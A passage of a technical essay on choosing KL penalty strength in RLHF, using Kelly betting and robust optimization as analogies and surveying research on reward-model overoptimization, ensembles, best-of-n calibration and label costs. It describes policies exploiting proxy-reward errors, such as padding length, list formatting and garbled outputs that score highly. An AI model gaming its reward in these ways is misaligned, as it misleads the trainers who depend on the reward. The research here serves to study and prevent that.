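Even a bettor who knows the exact odds has reason to bet less than full Kelly, because wealth can fall well below its starting level before it grows. For the 55% coin, the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth is at most 50% under full Kelly and 12.5% under half Kelly, by a formula from Busseti and colleagues. Many gamblers prefer half Kelly for this reason. *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* finds that partial-Kelly strategies closely match the choices of a person who dislikes risk more than Kelly's rule assumes, with half Kelly corresponding to twice the aversion. The popularity of half Kelly is therefore weak evidence about the right response to estimation error, and even weaker evidence about β.

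The growth curve bends down because losses from overbetting compound, and the bettor can calculate that effect exactly from the odds. Gao and colleagues' curve instead bends down because of the reward error itself. A trainer who doesn't know the error therefore doesn't know the curve, and resembles a bettor who is unsure of both the edge and how much a large stake reduces growth.

Bettors usually know how noisy their estimates are, because the standard error follows from the number of tosses. But the standard error doesn't include systematic error. Suppose the bettor's records wrongly show 60% heads for the 55% coin because someone left out some of the tails. The estimated edge is 0.20, twice the true one, so the right fraction of the estimated Kelly stake is one half. As the records grow, the standard error approaches zero and the formula gives full Kelly, so the bettor stakes twice the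 correct amount and gets no growth. A trainer whose reward model was trained on biased comparisons has the same problem.

The formula also requires the error to have finite variance. As v grows without limit, the best fraction of the raw estimate falls to zero. A bettor can avoid this by ignoring impossible estimates, since no coin has an edge above 1. A trainer may have no such bound on the reward error, and training searches for the responses where the error is largest.

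Finally, a bettor sees the result of every bet and can correct the fraction, but in RLHF the true reward often stays hidden, so a run that went too far may look like a success. The trainer also has few earlier runs to judge the probability of each value of b from, and the best distance depends heavily on those probabilities. In the example with b at 0.5 or 2, the best distance is 1.25 if the worse value has a 20% chance and 0.59 if it has an 80% chance.

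## How does robust optimization set the amount of caution?

In robust optimization, the user chooses a set of plausible truths, called the ambiguity set, finds the worst of them for each available decision, and picks the decision whose worst case is best. The set usually contains everything within some distance, called the radius, of a best estimate. With a radius of zero, the user trusts the estimate completely, and a larger radius leads to a more cautious decision.

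Robust optimization gives the best decision for any radius of the uncertainty set, but the user has to choose the radius. Choosing β is a similar problem, because a KL penalty protects a policy against an imaginary adversary who alters the rewards, and β determines how large the alterations can be.

### A worst-case bettor

The 55% coin from the betting section has an estimated edge of 0.10, so the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. A bettor who wants protection against any edge within a radius of 0.05 around that estimate would bet for the worst case, an edge of 0.05, and stake 5%. If the radius is 0.10 or more, the coin might be fair or worse, so a robust bettor would not bet.

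Economists often replace this hard limit with a price. The adversary may choose any coin but pays 1/θ for each nat of KL divergence between that coin and the estimated one. A larger θ means that the bettor worries more about error. Maenhout (2004) studied an investor facing such an adversary and found that the investor holds less of the risky asset. Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023), in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*, give the share of wealth invested as

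(expected excess return / variance) × 1/(γ + θ),

where γ is the investor's aversion to risk. A Kelly bettor maximizes the logarithm of wealth, which corresponds to γ = 1. The robust share is therefore 1/(1 + θ) of the Kelly share, or half Kelly at θ = 1.

A short calculation confirms this. Against a KL-penalized adversary, the worst-case value of any payoff f, including the penalty, is −(1/θ) × ln E[exp(−θf)]. If f is the logarithm of wealth W, then exp(−θf) is W^(−θ), so the bettor minimizes the average of W^(−θ). An investor with risk aversion 1 + θ and no doubts about the odds minimizes the same average. For the 55% coin at θ = 1, the bettor stakes 5.01% of wealth, and the adversary lowers the chance of heads to 52.5%.

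The formula covers only ambiguity about the average return. Balter and colleagues distinguish this from misspecification, where returns may also depend on earlier returns. Such dependence does not change how much an investor with logarithmic utility invests, because that investor considers only current opportunities, but other investors do respond to it. In an example with γ = 3, allowing for misspecification cut the initial investment to less than half of what ambiguity alone would justify.

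A radius and a penalty also lead to different bets when the edge changes. Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, shows that a fixed radius subtracts a constant from the edge, whereas Maenhout's rule, which uses a penalty, scales down the whole bet.

| Estimated edge | Kelly stake | Stake with radius 0.05 | Stake with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 0 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
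| 0.20 | 20% | 15% | 10% |

A bettor with a positive estimated edge always stakes something when robust optimization penalizes the worst case for its distance from the estimate, but the best decision can be to stake nothing when the worst case may fall anywhere within a fixed radius of the estimate.

Pathak also objects that Maenhout let the penalty weight on the adversary's KL divergence vary with the investor's expected utility for mathematical convenience, and that this breaks the method's link to worst-case theory. Balter and colleagues later showed that a suitable limit on the KL divergence produces the same scaling. With logarithmic utility the penalty weight is constant, so this dispute does not affect the comparison with Kelly.

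### Covering the truth with a stated probability

One way to choose the radius is to make the ambiguity set just large enough for a statistical guarantee. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, start with n equally weighted observations. Their ambiguity set contains every reweighting whose divergence from equal weights is at most ρ/n, where ρ comes from the chi-squared distribution. With ρ = 2.71, the probability that the robust estimate is no higher than the best achievable true reward approaches 95% as n grows.

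For large n, the worst-case average reward of a decision is approximately

average reward − √(ρ × variance / n).

The robust user therefore deducts about 1.64 standard errors from the estimated reward of each decision. Quadrupling the data halves the deduction.

A user could subtract this term directly, but the resulting problem is usually hard to solve because it may have many local optima. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) uses the robust version as a tractable substitute and reports better test performance than ordinary training on several classification problems.

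Reweighting the data cannot add outcomes that the data do not contain, but sets based on Wasserstein distance can include them. This distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. However, the statistical guarantee for these sets improves more slowly as data are added. Duchi and colleagues cite a result by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn for light-tailed data, in which the guarantee tightens in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, making it twice as tight takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for reweighting.

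### Alternatives that the data could not rule out

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics, guard only against alternative models that would be hard to distinguish from the estimated one. Suppose someone generates data from one of two models, chosen at random, and an observer guesses whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is how often the observer guesses wrong. It is 50% for identical models and falls as the models become more different. The user chooses a level, such as 20%, and considers only alternatives that the observer would confuse with the estimated model at least that often.

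With 400 tosses, the standard error of the share of heads is about 2.5 percentage points. The observer guesses wrong when sampling noise exceeds half the gap between the two coins. For this to happen 20% of the time, half the gap must be 0.84 standard errors, which makes the whole gap about 4.2 points. A bettor who estimates 55% heads should guard against a coin that lands heads only 50.8% of the time. That coin's edge is 0.016, so the bettor should stake 1.6% of wealth.

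The table compares this rule with 95% coverage, assuming the sample is exactly 55% heads. The last column uses the best fractions from the betting section, which allow for sampling error on average instead of in the worst case.

| Tosses | Stake with 95% coverage | Stake with 20% detection error | Stake with best average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 900 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 9% |
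| 2,500 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9.6% |

The two robust rules nearly agree because a detection error of 20% corresponds to 1.68 standard errors and one-sided coverage of 95% corresponds to 1.64. The 20% and 95% levels are both conventions. With a detection error of 10%, the bettor who has seen 400 tosses would deduct 2.56 standard errors and stake nothing.

Balter and colleagues apply the detection rule to American shares, assuming 65 years of data. With an error of 20%, an investor who worries only about the average return should allow for a divergence of 0.02 nats per year. This lowers the worst-case excess return from 7.4% to about 4.2%. By their formula, an investor with logarithmic utility would then hold 57% of the Kelly share.

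### Weighing the cost of caution against its benefit

A conventional level such as 95% takes no account of what the caution costs. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, calculate that cost for decisions based on n observations. In their method too, the adversary pays 1/θ per unit of divergence, here measured from the observed data. With KL divergence and a small θ, performance on new data is approximately

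average reward = (average without caution) − Aθ²/2, and

variance of reward = (variance without caution) − 2Aθ,

where A is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Both lines also have corrections of order θ/n, which can be positive or negative. When θ is 0.1, its square is 0.01, so a little caution reduces the variance much more than the average.

A small step away from the best decision barely lowers the average, because the reward curve is flat at its peak. The variance is usually not at its minimum there, so the same step reduces it noticeably. For the 55% coin, θ = 0.1 lowers the stake from 10% to 9.1%, which reduces growth by 0.8% and the variance by 17%.

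Gotoh and colleagues use this difference to choose θ. They resample the original data with replacement many times, find the robust decision for each resample at several values of θ, and evaluate it on the original data. They plot average reward against variance and look for the point beyond which more caution reduces variance only slightly.

They tried this on portfolios of ten industry funds, using only 50 months of returns. At θ = 3, estimated variance was 42% lower and expected utility only 0.07% lower. Values of θ between 2 and 5 looked reasonable. Choosing θ by average utility alone would have set it to zero, and using confidence levels of 90% to 99% would have set it between 55 and 63. In three later 50-month periods, the portfolios based on confidence levels had low variance but much lower average utility.

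The confidence levels probably gave such extreme values partly because the ambiguity set had to cover the whole distribution of returns. Duchi and colleagues use a smaller radius, which only has to cover the value of the best decision.

Caution can even improve average performance. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, setting θ = 0.2 raised the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. Gotoh and colleagues show that such gains in the average are small and unreliable, and that they disappear as the amount of data grows.

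These results hold for small θ and for data drawn from the true distribution. With enough such data, the decision made without caution is close to the true peak, where the curve is flat. But a policy that maximizes a biased proxy may be far from the peak of true reward, in which case a small move towards the reference can change true reward substantially. If the policy is already overoptimized, the move raises true reward.

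### A budget for simultaneous errors

Assuming that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once also leads to excessive caution. Bertsimas and Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), limit how many can do so together.

Suppose a response's score is the sum of 100 separate ratings, each of which may be wrong by up to one point. In the worst case, the total is wrong by 100 points. But if the errors are independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the total being at least 30 points too high is at most exp(−30²/200), or about 1%. A budget that guards against 30 simultaneous worst-case errors is therefore enough for about 99% protection. The budget needed for a given level of protection grows with the square root of the number of ratings.

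Independence is a strong assumption for a reward model. If the judge prefers long answers, it may rate a long answer too highly on all 100 points, and a budget of 30 would be far too small.

### Calibrating without the true reward

A bettor sees actual coin tosses and an investor sees actual returns, but a reward trainer sees only labellers' comparisons, mostly between responses from the reference policy. Statistical coverage and resampling therefore account only for noise in the labels. To account for biases that labellers share and for responses missing from the comparisons, the trainer would need true rewards for a sample of the trained policy's responses.

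The trainer can calculate detection errors without knowing any true rewards. Suppose the reward model gives no credit for some feature, and the alternative hypothesis is that the feature is worth 0.2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, responses with the feature would win 55% of comparisons against otherwise identical responses, instead of 50%. About 290 such comparisons reduce the detection error to 20%.

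If a garbled summary never appears in the comparisons, the data may be equally likely whether its true reward is 3 or −3. The detection error is then 50% no matter how many comparisons the trainer collects, so the rule excludes neither value. The trainer has to set some other limit on how bad the summary could be.

Shared bias causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, labellers overrate agreement by 0.5 points. Fewer than 50 comparisons between responses that differ only in agreement are enough to bring the detection error between the reward model and the true reward below 20%. The rule then excludes the true reward from the ambiguity set, because the biased labels count as evidence against it.

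A trainer who has a range for each error can set Bertsimas and Sim's error budget without true rewards, but the ranges must come from elsewhere. Gotoh and colleagues describe satisficing, in which the user sets a minimum acceptable reward and picks the decision that achieves it over the largest ambiguity set. This also requires no true rewards, but the actual error may be larger than the resulting radius, which is how much error the policy can tolerate.

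### Robust value and robust regret

Critics object that worst-case decisions give up too much when the worst case is unlikely. For instance, Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule often gave up reward to prevent a decline that would not have happened.

Robust regret is a less pessimistic standard than robust value, which maximizes the lowest reward. A robust-regret rule minimizes the largest regret, where regret is how much less a decision earns than the best available decision would have earned under the same truth. If every decision does badly under some truth, that truth has little influence on the rule, because no other choice would have helped much.

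The two rules can be compared on the best-of-n curve from the betting section, where the gain in true reward at distance d is 2d − b·d² and b is either 0.5 or 2.

| Rule | Distance | KL (nats) | Gain if b = 0.5 | Gain if b = 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Best average gain | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Robust regret | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

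Under robust value, the trainer assumes the worse curve and stops at its peak. The trainer goes twice as far under robust regret, because stopping early would lose a lot if the better curve were true. Maximizing the average gain requires the trainer to assign probabilities to the two values of b, but neither robust rule does.

Minimizing worst-case regret can remove a bettor's caution entirely. On the approximate growth curve, the regret from staking x when the edge is μ is (μ − x)²/2, so overbetting and underbetting by the same amount produce equal regret. If the plausible edges extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, the full Kelly stake for the estimated edge minimizes the largest regret.

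This makes robust regret a poor guide when some outcomes are unacceptable. In the three-response example, suppose the garbled summary's true reward could be 3, 0 or −3, while the good summary is certainly worth 1. Maximizing robust value always selects the good summary. Minimizing robust regret selects the garbled one a third of the time, because regret also includes the loss from missing a reward of 3. If the garbled summary's true reward is −3, the average true reward is −0.33, worse than the reference policy's 0.06.

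### Robust regret in training from human feedback

Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply robust regret to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They accept that keeping a policy near its reference can be useful, but argue that it also suppresses valuable improvements and doesn't specify what the policy should maximize. They change the reward instead of adding a KL penalty.

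Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the proxy reward. For each prompt, this lets an adversary change the average rewards of the responses by a limited total amount. The adversary can cause the most regret by using the entire amount to raise the reward of one response that has a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy. The best defence is to give some probability to the responses with the next-highest proxy rewards, as well as to the top-scoring one.

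In the three-response example, the policy gives only the garbled summary when the budget is 2 points or less. At 3 points, it gives the garbled summary 83% of the time and the good one 17%. Under robust value with the same budget, the policy gives each of these summaries 50% of the time.

Wang and colleagues prove that robust regret does at least as well as robust value if the proxy ranks the responses to a prompt correctly and errs only in the gaps between their scores. The theorem does not apply to this example because the proxy's ranking is wrong, and robust value earns a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.17 for robust regret.

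The exact solution also does not depend on the reference policy. As the budget grows, it approaches equal probability for every possible response, most of which would be nonsense for a language model. The practical algorithm starts from the reference policy and limits each update by clipping, so it does not move straight to that solution.

The algorithm slightly modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how its score compares with the others'. Wang and colleagues add a bonus that is larger for responses with a high proxy reward and a low probability. They still use the policy's KL divergence from the reference in training, as a gauge of the likely reward error. They increase the adversary's budget in proportion to this divergence, reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves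 away from the reference.

The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model served as the gold standard and agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows the highest gold reward for several of the methods, measured as the gain over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
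|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Robust regret had the highest peak, and robust value did worse than ordinary training with no robust correction. Wang and colleagues attribute robust value's result to excessive pessimism. But both robust methods received the same budget information, and a budget of zero would make robust value the same as ordinary training, so robust value may have done worse mainly because this budget was too large for it.

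None of the methods listed in the main comparison has an explicit KL penalty, so the comparison does not test the criticism of KL control. Robust regret still requires stopping in time, since Wang and colleagues note that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy has moved too far.

Choosing the budget also required gold scores. Wang and colleagues set its starting value by scoring a pilot sample of responses with both reward models, then tuned the remaining settings on gold scores for a validation set. A developer with these scores could instead use them to stop an ordinary GRPO run at its peak, which was 1.27 in this benchmark.

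## Can the reward error be measured well enough to set the strength?

A trainer can measure reward error with few labels on responses the reference policy often gives, but the best regularization strength depends mostly on responses it rarely gives. Measuring the error on those rare responses takes either a very large number of labels or labels on the trained policy's own outputs.

### Labels on the reference policy's responses

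The simplest method is to draw responses from the reference policy and collect trusted labels for them. A trusted label is a rating that the trainer accepts as the true reward, perhaps from a careful expert or a judge model too expensive to use throughout training. Comparing these ratings with the proxy rewards gives estimates of the correlation r and the mean squared error ε², the inputs to the chi-squared rules.

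A few hundred labels are enough to measure common errors. If both rewards are Gaussian, the standard error of the correlation after N labels is about (1 − r²)/√N. With r = 0.8 and 400 labels, the standard error is 0.018, and an error of that size in r changes the penalty weight σ√(1 − r²) by about 4%.

Rare errors are much harder to find. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives the garbled summary 1% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that 100 labelled responses include no garbled summary. The proxy then looks perfect, with an estimated correlation of 1, so the rule sets the penalty to zero and the resulting policy always gives the garbled summary. With 300 labels, the chance of missing the garbled summary falls to 5%. If the reference policy gave it once in a million responses, reducing the chance to 5% would take about three million labels.

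### Predicting true reward before training

The same labels can also predict the true reward at any regularization strength. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for the exact KL-regularized solution,

gain in true reward = covariance of true reward and w under the reference policy,

where w(y) is exp(r(y)/β) divided by its average, and r(y) is the proxy reward. The weight w is the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. To predict the true reward at some β, the trainer weights each labelled response by w and averages the true rewards. In the three-response example at β = 1, the weights are 0.74, 2.0 and 14.9, which give the correct true reward of 0.18.

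The prediction becomes less precise as β falls, because a few high-scoring responses then carry most of the weight. N labels on reference responses give about as much precision as N/(1 + χ²) labels on the trained policy's responses. If the proxy reward is Gaussian, 1 + χ² equals exp(2 × KL), so this equivalent number of labels shrinks exponentially as the KL grows.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Equivalent number of labels on the trained policy, from 1,000 on the reference |
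|---|---|
| 0.5 | 368 |
| 1 | 135 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that their estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though convergence was slower at small β. They used the same reward model as both the proxy and the true reward, so their tests did not cover reward error.

The formula also describes an ideal policy. In their experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the ideal reward at every KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. A trainer who picks β from the predicted curve and then trains with PPO may therefore get a true reward rather different from the predicted one.

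### Calibrating best-of-n sampling

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use labelled reference responses to choose n in best-of-n sampling. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, has four steps:

1. Draw responses from the reference policy, and score each one with both the proxy and the trusted judge.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
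3. Weight the true reward at each percentile by n × u^(n−1), the probability density with which best-of-n selects that percentile. The weighted average is the expected true reward at that n.
4. Find the n at which this expected reward stops rising. There, the average of (true reward) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) is zero. Round n to a whole number.

Labels on reference responses are more informative here than with a KL penalty. N of them are about as informative as 2N/n labels on the selected responses. At n = 100, where the KL divergence is about 3.6 nats, 1,000 labels are equivalent to 20, compared with fewer than one for a KL-regularized policy with Gaussian rewards at the same divergence. A trainer can do better by scoring many responses with the proxy, which takes little compute, and collecting trusted labels mainly for the top scorers.

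The expected true reward can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The gold scores for the riddle from Gao and colleagues followed a similar pattern. The claim holds if true reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases. A trainer can check for additional turns by using the labels to calculate the whole curve instead of searching for a single turning point.

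In one test, Khalaf and colleagues altered the rewards so that the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. They used HedgeTune to set the temperature of soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random, favouring those with high scores. When n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n earned around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, with trained reward models, HedgeTune found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, and chose the reference policy when the proxy was misleading from the start. That test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million gold scores, which a gold reward model can supply but people cannot.

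### Disagreement among reward models

A trainer without trusted labels can train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with and without reversing a quarter of the training labels. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons but with different random seeds.

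They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the last two methods prevented any decline in gold reward, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the same two methods reduced the decline but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty of β = 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold reward.

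An ensemble can therefore replace part of the penalty when its members' errors differ. But the simulated labels contained only random mistakes, not the biases that human labellers share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Equal accuracy on a fixed test set does not mean equal error after optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also questions whether such accuracy predicts how a trained policy will perform.

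Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat those from the reference policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

Even these ensembles missed errors that all members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree about borderline cases but generalize in the same wrong way to responses far from the training data.

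Averaging has the same limitation in theory. If each reward model's error is a shared bias plus independent noise with variance v, averaging n models reduces the noise variance to v/n but leaves the bias unchanged. Disagreement among the models measures only the noise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trained policies. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the models' shared average, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n.

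The guarantee is also weak under a light penalty. In the worst case, the constant in front of 1/√n is proportional to exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this expression is nearly five billion.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes an alternative that trains only one reward model. The model learns to give low scores to responses that a policy picks for their high scores, while still fitting the human comparisons. This can correct overestimates that the comparisons do not rule out. The method is less able to correct a bias in the comparisons, because the reward model still has to fit them. Penalizing disagreement does not always help either. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, it produced a lower peak gold reward than ordinary GRPO.

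### Labels on the trained policy's outputs

Trusted labels on the trained policy's outputs can reveal errors that every reward model shares. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) uses such labels to find the "proxy point", the proxy reward at which true reward begins to fall.

They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations using two rewards, one for wording similar to a human reply and one for matching its intent. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality as a substitute for the true reward. They then trained policies on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and recorded how this average changed. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination differed from the two separate peaks. To find it, they fitted a surface to all the results and took its highest point.

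Their best method then keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as possible while holding each reward at its proxy point. The trainer does not choose β directly, but with a single reward and exact optimization, a target reward corresponds to one value of β, as a KL budget does.

This method did better than PPO with a KL penalty when both used ten preliminary runs for tuning. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Another version searched for the proxy points within a single run of twice the usual length, repeatedly adjusting the targets and checking the evaluation score. This search sometimes stopped at a local peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

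*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a learned reward model, using the most conservative proxy point from several repeated runs. Gao and colleagues' curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL, so a proxy point may also carry over between training methods better than a KL limit.

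### The cost of detecting a decline

Automatic measures are almost free, but human labels are not. Suppose that a trainer compares two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) by their win rates, p₁ and p₂, against a fixed baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. Asking judges to compare the two checkpoints directly is cheaper. The last column below assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which the later checkpoint's win rate against the earlier one is the same as its win rate against the baseline, because the earlier checkpoint ties with the baseline.

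| Fall in win rate | Labels per checkpoint, against a baseline | Total labels, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 48% | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 | 785 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 195 |

Testing ten checkpoints against a baseline with 9,800 labels each would take 98,000 labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on about 65,000.

Even with this precision, developers would detect overoptimization late, because the true reward curve is flat near its peak. Suppose the policy beats the reference 60% of the time at its peak, and its margin above 50% is proportional to true reward. A fall to 58% means the policy has lost a fifth of its gain, which happens at 2.9 times the best KL divergence on Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. A fall to 55%, which takes about 1,500 labels per checkpoint to detect, happens at 4.6 times the best KL. Fitting a curve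 to all the checkpoints uses the labels more efficiently, but the result then depends on choosing the right curve shape.

The trusted labels may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the gap between labels and what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. More labels of the same kind do not close this gap.

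### When better policies make checkers look worse

Labels on the latest policy can also mislead a trainer whose reward combines several checks. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks in which a response succeeds only if it meets two requirements, such as a correct answer to a math problem and the right format. They consider a trainer who tests the format checker by measuring how often it scores a successful response above a failed one.

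As the policy learns the format, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers in the correct format. The checker has no reason to score these below the successes. If q is the share of failures that have the correct format, even a perfect format checker scores only

1 − q/2

on this test. In their mathematics experiment, training raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 42% to 98%, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format checker's test score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. Yet it still ranked successful responses above badly formatted ones 99.5% of the time.

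A trainer who strengthened the penalty because of this fall would be reacting to a change in the policy's mistakes, not to a worse reward. Retraining the checker on the latest outputs can make it worse, because those outputs contain few examples of bad format. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, such retraining made the checker less reliable on other policies' outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on outputs that fail the requirement it checks, and keeping such outputs in the training data.

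### Why a fixed dataset cannot reveal how wrong it is

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that no method can reliably estimate the error level from existing preference data alone when the data cover some actions poorly. The paper considers a setting where an adversary may have altered up to a fraction ε of the data.

Their proof uses a choice between two actions. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 ratings of 0 or 1, with 100 for response A and 9,900 for response B. All of A's ratings are 1, and B's average 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

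- The ratings are genuine, and A is better than B by 0.5.
- An adversary changed 1% of the ratings, all of them A's, from 0 to 1. A's true reward is 0, and B is better by 0.5.

The dataset is identical in both cases, so a method that works on clean data must choose A in both, and it loses 0.5 if the ratings are corrupt. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the adversary could alter proportionally more ratings.

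A trainer who knows that up to 1% of the ratings may be wrong can choose B to be safe, but will miss A if the data are clean. Zhang and colleagues give a more general algorithm that lowers its estimates of poorly covered actions by an amount that depends on ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to broader classes of models, but still assumes that the total amount of corruption is known.

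The problem disappears if the data cover every response well. With 5,000 ratings for each response, changing 100 of them moves an average by at most 0.02, so trusting the data does little harm whatever the error level. Preference data for a language model resemble the uneven case, since they contain few examples of the unusual responses that training may favour.

A learner that can collect new labels is in a better position because it can request thousands of new ratings of A. Zhang and colleagues cite an algorithm that handles an unknown error level this way, but it needs a helper policy that already explores widely enough. The advantage also depends on most of the new labels being right, since new ratings repeat the mistake if every labeller overrates A.

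### Trying many strengths without retraining

A trainer who can label new outputs still has to produce policies at different strengths to compare. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to do this after training just one. In the exact solution, the trained policy's probabilities divided by the reference policy's are proportional to exp(r/β). Raising that ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr/β), so the policy for strength β/λ is

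π₀(y) × [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]^λ, rescaled to add up to one.

In the three-response example, applying λ = 2 to the policy for β = 1 gives exactly the policy for β = 0.5. Setting λ between 0 and 1 strengthens the penalty, and setting it above 1 weakens it.

A language model cannot rescale over all possible responses, so the method approximates this by mixing the two models' predictions at each token. To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained a summarization model at β = 0.1 and simulated strengths from 0.2 to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries on 1,000 prompts. The simulated policies performed much like policies retrained at each strength, and both sets of results showed that 0.1 was too strong.

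Overoptimization also appeared when λ was too high in another task, rewriting a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. The model did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a promising strength, then retraining only at that strength. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports that the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark also changes with the mixing weight.

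This reduces the amount of training needed but not the amount of labelling, because each simulated strength still needs its own trusted labels. The method also covers only the policies that a single KL penalty can produce, so it cannot be used to evaluate reference resets, for example, which sometimes gave more true reward than any constant β.

### The bias from picking the best run

Comparing many regularization strengths on a noisy measure makes the best-scoring one look better than it is. Khalaf and colleagues describe a similar effect in best-of-n sampling, which they compare to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

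Suppose ten strengths all produce policies that are exactly as good as the reference, and the trainer measures each one's win rate against the reference with 400 labels. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring run will appear to win about 54% of comparisons. It doesn't matter which run the trainer chooses, since all ten are equally good, but the trainer may wrongly conclude that training helped.

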